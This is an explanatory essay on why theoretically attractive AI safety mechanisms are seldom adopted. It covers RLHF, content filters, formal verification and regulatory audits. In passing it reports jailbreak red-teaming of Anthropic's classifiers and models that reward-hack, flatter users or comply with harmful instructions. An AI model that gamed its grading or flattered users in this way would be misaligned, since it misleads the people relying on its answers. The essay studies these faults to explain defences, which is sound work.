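# Why theoretically attractive AI safety mechanisms are often not adopted

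## Adoption and four explanations for its absence

An AI safety mechanism is a technique, rule or institution meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Some are methods for training or checking a model. Others are legal duties, such as reporting accidents, and a few are promises, for instance to stop training a model that turns out to be dangerous. A handful are now routine at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many more are promising in theory but little used.

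The case for an AI safety mechanism usually consists of a proof, a game-theoretic argument or a record of success in another field. Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a weaker judge decides, relies on an argument about incentives. If a lie is harder to defend than the truth, the honest side should win. Supporters of mandatory incident reporting point to aviation. All of these arguments have conditions. A proof covers only what the specification covers, an incentive argument holds for players who resemble the ones in the model, and a practice that works for airlines may depend on things that AI companies lack. The arguments also concern what happens once somebody uses the mechanism, not who would pay for it or why.

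### From proposal to working use

Uptake, the extent to which a mechanism is in use, has four levels. A *proposed* mechanism exists only as a description. A *piloted* one has been tried on a real system or a real case, with no commitment to keep it. A mechanism *adopted in form* has been written into law or rules, or announced by a company, but does not yet have the effect that the theory predicted. A mechanism *in working use* has that effect. For example, an audit can delay a release, or a report of one company's accident changes what other companies do.

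Formal adoption is easily mistaken for working use. Sociologists call the gap between them "decoupling", and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes two kinds. In the first, the formal policy has little to do with daily practice. A school principal, for example, can introduce a teaching policy without being in the classroom to see what teachers do with it. In the second, people follow the policy, but it has little effect on its intended outcome.

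Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months later and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The 95 percent without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it above every other criterion or lets it overrule other evidence, and the employer decides whether its tool meets that test. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have judged its tool out of scope, or may have kept an audit private, so outsiders cannot count the employers that are breaking the law.

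Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of a review by the State Comptroller, reports that three quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the department in charge. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Even full compliance would leave the second kind of decoupling, because the law requires employers to publish the rates but sets no limit on how biased a tool may be.

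Company announcements raise a similar difficulty. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments that the US government obtained in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which can be stolen), the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores count only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and companies have legitimate reasons not to disclose their security measures. The zeros are therefore weak evidence that those companies did nothing to protect their weights, though much better evidence that outsiders could not check whether they had.

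A newer promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". By signing, the companies formally adopted these controls. The controls will be in working use if an outside evaluator's findings start to change what a signatory builds or releases.

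### The four explanations in one inequality

There are four broad explanations for why an AI safety mechanism that looks good in theory goes unused. It may cost too much. Demand may be weak because customers, insurers and governments don't reward its use. Developers may face a coordination problem, in which each is willing to adopt the mechanism only if its rivals do too. Or the theory may be wrong, and the mechanism would not do what its supporters expect.

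A simple inequality holds all four. It is an illustration with invented numbers, in arbitrary units, and not an estimate of anything. A developer adopts a mechanism if

*pB* + *D* > *C* + *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the mechanism works, and *B* is the developer's share of the harm avoided if it works. *D* is the reward for adopting it, or the penalty avoided, set by customers, insurers and the state. *C* is the direct cost, and *L* is the sales lost to rivals who do not adopt.

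With *p* = 0.5, *B* = 20, *D* = 5, *C* = 10 and *L* = 12, the left side is 10 + 5 = 15 and the right side is 22, so no developer adopts. If all the rivals adopt too, nobody loses sales to a less careful competitor, so *L* disappears and the left side, still 15, exceeds the right side, now 10. This is a pure coordination problem, because every developer would adopt if the others did but none will go first. If the mechanism is less reliable than its supporters think, and *p* is 0.1, the left side drops to 2 + 5 = 7. That is less than 10, so developers would not adopt even if all their rivals did.

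The inequality so far counts only the developer's gains and losses. Let *E* be the harm avoided for other people, and set it at 180. Fines, insurance discounts and sales lost to a rival move money from one party to another, so *D* and *L* roughly cancel out for society as a whole. Adoption is therefore worthwhile for society if *p*(*B* + *E*) exceeds *C*.

| Case | Developer's gain against cost | Developer adopts? | Society's gain against cost | Worth having? |
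|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5, rivals do not adopt | 15 against 22 | No | 100 against 10 | Yes |
| *p* = 0.5, rivals adopt | 15 against 10 | Yes | 100 against 10 | Yes |
| *p* = 0.1, rivals adopt | 7 against 10 | No | 20 against 10 | Yes |
| *p* = 0.04, rivals adopt | 5.8 against 10 | No | 8 against 10 | No |

When *p* is 0.1, the developers are right by their own standards to refuse even a joint agreement, although the public is right to want one. Non-use is the correct outcome for everyone only in the bottom row.

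The gap between *B* and *B* + *E* is familiar in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of a system that produces fake intimate images, which harm the person depicted. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the same reasoning to preparing for accidents that prevention fails to stop. A company that prepares pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the entire industry, so companies invest too little.

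In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the commercial contest, in which a developer that slows down loses sales, from that of the shared hazard, in which harm falls on others. The paper models three competing developers during the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, developers that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. Removing the commercial contest first closes over nine tenths of this difference in risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference and the shared hazard for the rest. Restraint by one developer achieves far less than the common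 rule because its rivals slow down only partway.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and then fitted the strength of the contest to make that choice rational. The contest's share therefore includes whatever the other forces cannot explain. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Such changes do not alter the qualitative finding that a rule binding everybody does much more than one company's good conduct.

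Only some races pose a coordination problem. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a repeated game between two teams, in which skipping safety makes a team *s* times as fast but brings a probability *p*ᵣ of disaster. If *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams learn to be safe without help. If it is below 1 − 1/*s*, the teams do better collectively by skipping safety. The coordination problem arises only between these two bounds. For *s* = 1.5, the bounds are about 0.78 and 0.33, so the problem covers a little under half of the possible values of *p*ᵣ.

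People playing a game of this kind do not follow the formula very closely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants chose, round by round, between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The details differ from the 2020 game, but under that game's bounds, safety should have been the easy choice at a 90 percent risk. Participants still chose the unsafe move often, and no less often at 90 percent than at 60. The preregistered hypotheses all failed. In an exploratory analysis, players tended to turn unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. This pattern still needs to be tested, and it comes from individuals playing for small stakes, but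 it fits the idea that a rival's actions can matter more than the size of the risk.

### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety often use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making an AI system safe. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *alignment tax*, an entry on a forum where many safety researchers write, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so there is no reason to build the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so developers can only choose between an unsafe system and none.

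Christiano distinguished between *reducing* the tax, by improving methods that are already easy to align or finding cheaper ways to align the others, and *paying* it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists two ways to get the tax paid, which are persuading individual companies and helping groups of them coordinate. In the inequality, reducing the tax lowers *C*, while paying it requires a higher *D*, a smaller *L*, or a developer who gives the harm more weight. Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) shared the talk, and in a comment there the researcher Rohin Shah read one half of the policy work in Christiano's scheme as improving the ability to pay.

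*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, argues that developers adopt the mechanisms that give the most safety for the money only in some situations. They do so when they share the concern about safety but are in a hurry, or when employees who understand the risk can bargain over which measures to take. When the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, developers have reason to satisfy those groups, and adoption depends on how easy a measure is to explain and verify and on which constituencies happen to like it.

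A company may earn the reward *D* just for appearing to have a safety mechanism. For example, an ethics committee with no power over releases might have *p* = 0 and a cost of 3. If it earns a *D* of 5, it passes the test, and the company has adopted something that reduces no harm. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that this happens on a large scale because regulatory pressure increases visible structures faster than actual control, but it does not test the idea.

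### Telling the explanations apart

In the opening example, all four explanations are correct at once. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer would adopt the mechanism alone if *C* fell from 10 to 2, if *D* rose from 5 to 13, or if the mechanism were certain to work. It would also adopt if its rivals were bound to do the same. Looking for a single cause of non-adoption is therefore often a mistake. It is more useful to find cases where one of the terms changed and check whether adoption changed with it.

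If a safety mechanism becomes cheaper and its use does not rise, something other than price was limiting it. File formats for AI models come close to such a case. Developers often share models in a format called pickle, which can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that few developers on model-sharing sites had switched to safer formats such as Safetensors. It suggests usability, inertia and a lack of incentives as the reasons, but did not test them against each other. The example is also imperfect because switching is inconvenient, even though a price does not reflect that inconvenience.

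If weak demand is the explanation, adoption should rise when incentives change, such as when customers insist on a mechanism, insurers charge less for using it, or regulators collect fines for not using it. In New York, the incentives may even discourage employers from publishing audits. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an employer who publishes an unflattering audit may give people evidence for larger claims.

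If companies adopt a mechanism once their rivals are also bound to it, coordination was the obstacle. Cases that isolate this effect are rare, because a law that binds every rival usually also brings penalties, so *L* falls and *D* rises at the same time. An agreement without penalties, such as the White House accord, is a better test. As Gan points out, the accord does not limit how fast the signatories develop AI, so it cannot show whether they would slow down together, but it could show whether they will accept outside audits together. If they do not, the result would be harder to interpret, since a company that doubts its rivals will keep their word still expects to lose sales.

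An error in the theory becomes visible when somebody pays for a mechanism, uses it in earnest and does not get the promised result, so nobody can observe one in a mechanism that has never been piloted. Comparing companies can sometimes at least rule this explanation out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' published rules for linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. On risk treatment, a developer that matched the best practice already shown by its peers would score 54 percent, and the median developer scored 33 points lower. Ignorance of how to do better can hardly explain that gap. Low scores on risk analysis are more excusable, according to the study, because some of the methods needed for a good score may not exist yet.

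All of these tests need to cover mechanisms that were adopted as well as ones that were not. Studying only the unused ones can show what they have in common, but not what predicts adoption. If eight out of ten unused mechanisms were expensive, for example, but so were eight out of ten in daily use, the comparison would not support the cost explanation.

The natural comparison is with methods for training models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from a model instead. Both methods have spread even though they are open to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, so a mechanism can be adopted while *p* is still well below one.

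## Training from feedback and content filters: mechanisms that were adopted

RLHF began as safety research. A system trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions and learns to favor those that earn a higher score, called the reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. A formula for scrambling an egg, for instance, would have to work from a robot's sensor readings. A rough approximation can lead to reward hacking, and the paper connects this difficulty to wider concerns about AI systems with the wrong objectives. Paul Christiano, who later spoke about reducing the alignment tax, and his coauthors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

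In their method, a person watches two video clips of the system's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the main system trains on the reward model's scores. If the clips have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the estimated chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

The reward model scores each clip and uses the difference between two scores to predict which clip a person will prefer. If the scores are equal, each clip has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring clip a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices people made. People kept judging new clips while the system learned, which prevented the system from exploiting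 flaws in the reward model.

Much of the paper is about the cost of human feedback. These systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having people score all of it would be too expensive. With a reward model, people had to judge less than 1 percent of the system's behavior. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

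### InstructGPT

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next word of internet text. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike said that GPT-3, if asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random webpage would continue.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The training had three steps:

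1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A reward model learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the scores. This step needed no new human ratings.

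In the third step the model does not simply maximize the reward *r*. Averaged over many examples, it maximizes

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)] + *γ* log *π*(*z*)

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer, *π* is the probability that the model gives to a text, and *π*₀ is the probability it gave before the third step. The middle term penalizes the model for moving far from *π*₀, to limit reward hacking, since a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. The last term rewards the model for still being able to predict *z*, a passage from GPT-3's original training text.

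OpenAI trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and at every size the raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which was over 100 times its size. Between the two largest models, they chose InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. The test favored InstructGPT somewhat because many prompts came from customers who were already using an early version of it. But the results were much the same for prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and for raters who had not contributed to the training.

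The first version, without the last term, did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. This decline is called an alignment tax. Adding the last term made the decline smaller on every test without weakening the raters' preference for the model's answers. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on one test of common sense, though it still trailed on translation and two reading tests. Increasing the penalty for drift instead was less effective, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

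The method also required little additional computing. Its third step took 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Axios reported that by January 2022 InstructGPT was the default model for OpenAI's paying developers.

### Post-training in 2026

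Post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, has changed a great deal since InstructGPT, as the newsletter Interconnects AI describes. By 2024, open recipes had added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for example by running code or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek put this method at the center of its R1 model. As of 2026, several developers train many specialist models, one per domain, and then merge them by having a general model write its own answers and learn to match what the relevant specialist would have written.

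Developers still use human feedback, though it is now one part of a larger training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, calls it a crucial tool. Lambert adds that even reasoning models, which learn mainly from verifiable rewards, are trained with large amounts of RLHF.

The feedback increasingly comes from other models. A statistical review with the same title as the textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarizing while costing much less, but has many of the same problems. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, the RLHF stage uses the prompts from a well-known collection of human preferences but not the human ratings, and every reward comes from a freely available reward model. The alignment tax also remains. Training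 on the whole collection of prompts without filtering made the model noticeably worse at coding.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

Feedback training changes how a model tends to respond. A content filter is a separate check that screens the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that most closed models that developers access over the internet have some built-in protection of this kind.

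Anthropic published unusually detailed figures on its filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The filters were mainly meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. The researchers started from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. It allowed explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not obtaining restricted chemicals. They had a language model write many examples of both kinds and trained the filters on them. One filter checked requests, and another checked answers as the model wrote them and could stop it partway through.

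Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a prototype content filter that was secure but unusable. Testers were offered up to $15,000 to break it, but in over 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the roughly 183 active testers got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It reduced the success rate of machine-written attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a week-long public trial with 339 participants, one found a universal jailbreak.

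A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* announced a successor that adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests. The first version's figures were 23.7 and 0.38 percent, but the two refusal rates come from different tests, so comparing them exaggerates the progress on refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer comparison by measuring an implementation of the older design alongside three newer ones.

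| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe first, probe and filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

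Reading the request and the answer together made the filter harder to fool but more expensive to run. Most of the savings came from running this larger filter only on traffic flagged by a check that needs less computation. In the final design, this check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it writes. For one mid-sized open model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while even a small separate filter takes about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger filter. General progress in AI also helped, since switching the larger filter to a newer model cut costs threefold by itself.

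The computation the filters required therefore fell by a factor of almost 29, while refusals fell by about a third. The evidence that the filters also became safer is much weaker. Testers of the final design found only one serious failure, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four. A difference this small could be due to luck, and the designs were also tested on different models.

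Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier system's costs had limited its practical use, and they built the final design to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. This fits the cost explanation, but a company using a filter it improved itself is weak evidence. Adoption of the cheaper design by other developers would be stronger evidence. OpenAI already uses a similar arrangement, in which a light topic filter triggers a more expensive check.

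### Why these mechanisms spread

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares how widely developers use different technical safeguards. Almost all of the most advanced models undergo adversarial training, in which a developer collects hostile inputs that make a model misbehave and trains the model to handle them properly. Developers have made little use in production of formal verification or interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations.

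One explanation is that the successful mechanisms improved the product, could be adopted by one company alone and showed results quickly. RLHF improved the product because customers wanted a model that followed instructions, and the training that reduced false and toxic answers also taught the model to do this. In the inequality from the previous section, RLHF had a large *D*, the reward for adopting.

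Unlike training from feedback, content filters offer nothing to a customer with harmless questions. They use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate requests, so developers need another reason to adopt them. François and colleagues identify reputational risk as a key motive where regulation is unsettled, and add that laws on copyright and child abuse material can also require controls on a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had a further reason, because its safety framework allowed it to release more dangerous models only with adequate safeguards, so a good filter could make a release possible. A mechanism can evidently spread without improving the product, provided that its drawbacks are small and somebody rewards or demands it.

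The second part of the explanation, that a company can train on feedback or install a filter without its rivals' agreement, is true but does not distinguish these mechanisms from ones that were not adopted. A company can also study its own model's internals or try to prove properties of its own software without that agreement. Being able to act alone may still matter when comparing these mechanisms with ones that need several parties, such as a joint pause.

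Quick results better distinguish the adopted mechanisms from the others. Developers could measure how often people preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. They can also measure the percentage of attacks that a filter blocks, and check adversarial training by repeating the attacks. But Bengio and colleagues write that interpretability methods are not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model, and that experts disagree about their promise. The probe in Anthropic's newer filter is a partial exception. It grew out of the company's interpretability research and went into a production system once it could detect harmful content with almost no extra computation. It does not provide evidence that a model is safe in general, which is what many interpretability researchers are after.

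This is still a comparison of a few techniques that were already known to have been adopted or not. Adoption may also lead to measurement, rather than the other way around, because companies put more effort into measuring what they already use.

### Whether the market selected for safety

If companies adopt whatever pleases customers and quickly improves a metric, the mechanisms in daily use may not be the ones that make AI safest. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) similarly argue that training on human preferences is good for developing products but bad for providing safety guarantees. RLHF adapts a model to a job, such as following instructions. To guarantee safety as well, training on raters' preferences would have to remove every unsafe ability the model picked up from its original training data.

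They give several reasons why this cannot be assured. Raters make mistakes and contradict each other, the reward model may generalize incorrectly from their choices, and no set of examples covers everything a general-purpose model can do. Testing cannot assure it either, because even a simple program has too many possible paths to check them all. A tester who samples some of them can predict that the program is reliable but cannot guarantee it. The same is true of a language model, which has far more possible conversations. Later training, even on harmless examples, may also weaken a model's safety training.

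InstructGPT shows how product goals can shape training from feedback. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The resulting model usually obeyed harmful instructions. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but more toxic when asked to be toxic. Later developers did train models to refuse, but the ratings cause other faults. People tend to reward agreement, so models learn to flatter. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a haiku without mentioning its incorrect syllable count. Raters also struggle to judge answers that require expert knowledge, a weakness that debate between AI systems is meant to fix.

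Training a model to be harmless, the most widely adopted safety method, contributed very little against determined attackers in a comparison by Sharma and colleagues. They reran a sample of their testers' prompts on different versions of the same system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and harmlessness training lowered this only to about 14 percent. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2 percent, and adding a second filter on answers lowered it to 0.5 percent. The testers had designed their prompts to get past a model that already had the training, so the training may do much more for ordinary users.

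Defenders of RLHF can reply that a safer method does no good if nobody uses it. Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on models with real customers shows researchers what fails, and that RLHF is a component of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people. They concede that this approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with such systems. The filters also support the defenders' case, because developers measured the gap that feedback training left, and at least one of them paid to narrow it with a mechanism that customers had not asked for.

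That reply is strongest for misuse, where a failure is easy to recognize and embarrassing for the company. A filter for questions about chemical weapons does nothing about flattery, or about a model that games its own grading. Progress on such faults is also possible, at least where tests for them already exist. Anthropic has since had Claude train other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, and this produced improvements on all ten without making the models less capable.

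## Formal verification

Unlike testing, formal verification covers every case, including those nobody tried. If the proof is valid and the specification is right, the system cannot fail in any way the specification rules out. Even so, AI developers hardly use formal verification in production.

People use "formal verification" for two different plans: proving that an AI system is itself safe, and proving that the ordinary software around it, such as the operating system or the program that delivers its answers to customers, is free of certain faults. During 2026, proofs about software became far cheaper, while a £59 million British program for guaranteeing the safety of AI systems turned to cybersecurity.

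### A spending limit with a proof

Suppose an AI agent can make payments, but only through a routine that must never spend more than $100 in total. The routine keeps a counter, *spent*, which starts at zero. When the agent requests a payment of *a* dollars, the routine checks whether *spent* + *a* is at most 100. If it is, the routine pays and adds *a* to *spent*. Otherwise it refuses.

The specification is a precise statement of what must hold: after any sequence of requests, *spent* ≤ 100. There are far too many sequences to test, but a short proof covers them all:

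1. At the start, *spent* is 0, which is at most 100.
2. Suppose *spent* is at most 100 before a request. If the routine pays, it has just confirmed that the new value is at most 100. If it refuses, the value stays the same.
3. The limit therefore holds after the first request, and after every later one.

The checker is a small program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. Lean, a language in which mathematicians and programmers write proofs that a computer can check, has such a checker. Since it rejects invalid proofs no matter who wrote them, people can use proofs from an AI model they do not trust. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a funder's slogan for this, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

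A valid proof can still rest on assumptions that don't hold on a real computer, such as that a counter can grow without limit. If the computer stores the counter in eight bits, it can hold numbers only up to 255. Larger sums wrap around, so 256 becomes 0.

| Request | Sum as the computer stores it | Decision | Counter | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 60 | Pay | 60 | $60 |
| $50 | 110 | Refuse | 60 | $60 |
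| $30 | 90 | Pay | 90 | $90 |
| $200 | 290, which wraps to 34 | Pay | 34 | $290 |

The routine has paid out $290, yet every step of the proof is correct and the counter never exceeded 100. The mistake is in the specification, which limits the counter rather than the total paid. If the specification were "the payments add up to at most 100", step 2 of the proof would fail until the programmer fixed the wrapping. Both specifications have another gap, because a routine that refuses every request would satisfy them.

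### Proving an AI system safe

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed extending this method to AI systems that act in the world. Their paper, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

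The payment routine's specification concerned one number inside a computer, so verifying it required no world model. Proving that a controller will not black out a city would require a model of generators, power lines and the weather.

Such a guarantee is usually a limit on probability. One form, which Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, gives as an example, compares the risk of harm with the risk if the system did nothing. In symbols, for every world model *W* in some set,

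*P*(harm | system acts, *W*) − *P*(harm | system does nothing, *W*) ≤ *ε*

The set covers uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability. If engineers don't know whether a cable fails once in ten years or once in thirty, the set includes both rates and the proof must hold for both.

Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one can be much easier. One kind of evidence is a barrier function, a formula that assigns a number to each state of the system. The number must be zero or less at the start and positive in every dangerous state, and no permitted step may change it from zero or less to positive. *spent* − 100 is a barrier function for the payment counter. No person could write down a suitable formula for a power grid, but a neural network might learn one, and a small checker could then confirm that it has these properties.

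Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt all three parts. The specification is the hardest to supply. Engineers can state a limit on voltage, but there is no agreed formal definition of manipulating a user or of causing harm in general. Defenders recommend starting in narrow domains, where acceptable limits are easier to write. Ammann's document also includes plans for research on how people affected by a system could decide which risks they accept, and how to combine their preferences. Both ideas help with a grid controller, but they don't provide a specification for general-purpose assistants, which are most of what frontier developers sell.

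World models may also be too crude. Nobody can predict exactly what a new molecule will do in a human body, or how a paragraph will affect its reader. But an imprecise model can still support a valid proof if it errs in the safe direction. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list of research teams in the British program, describes the aim of building models that "soundly over approximate" a domain, meaning they allow everything that can really happen and perhaps more. A monitor can also compare the real world with the model during operation and hand control to a simpler backup system when they disagree. However, a cautious model may allow so many disasters that no useful guarantee follows. This defense of imprecise models is convincing for engineered systems with known physics, but much less so for biology or human behavior.

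The size of modern neural networks is the most widely cited obstacle. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned online overview from the Delegation Risk Framework, puts the reach of current verifiers at about a million neurons in special cases. GPT-3, from 2020, has about 4.7 million comparable units, so by this rough count the gap in size is only about fivefold. The gap between the properties verifiers can prove and those AI safety requires is much larger. Verifiers mostly prove local robustness, which means that for one given input *x*, every input within a small distance of *x* gets the same classification. A proof that a slightly altered photograph of a stop sign still counts as a stop sign is useful, but it covers only alterations of that one photograph, whereas a rule such as "Never help anyone build a weapon" has to hold for every possible conversation.

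Defenders of formal verification reply that nobody has to verify the large network. It can propose a plan, a program or a small controller, and the verifier can check the proposal before anyone uses it. With this arrangement, called a gatekeeper, the proof has to cover only the proposal, not the unverifiable model that produced it.

A 2026 survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents found that blocking unsafe actions does not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. In the payment example, an agent whose action the gatekeeper blocks may stop halfway, having bought the flight but not the hotel, and that would still satisfy the specification. To rule this out, the specification must also define task completion, which is often harder than writing a prohibition.

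Formal verification may also have limits in principle. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, extended the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI and used the result to argue for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Results of this type generally rule out any single method that works for every system. They still allow proofs about particular systems, but they are a reason not to treat any one proof as final.

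### ARIA's change of course

The most prominent attempt to build a gatekeeper was Safeguarded AI, a program of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the program's budget as £59 million.

The program was originally meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. According to Ammann, this demonstration was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers. One group of researchers would make tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would try the results in real industries.

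ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main grant closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Many of the skills the program had meant to fund now seemed likely to develop without its funding. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win the grant, and quickly agreed when a colleague suggested stopping at once. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools.

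ARIA then dropped its planned second round of grants for physical applications, though it let the existing projects finish. The team on one of them had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain to find uses for the method. These applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general chat interface. ARIA wrote that progress had refuted the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use a comparable model without one.

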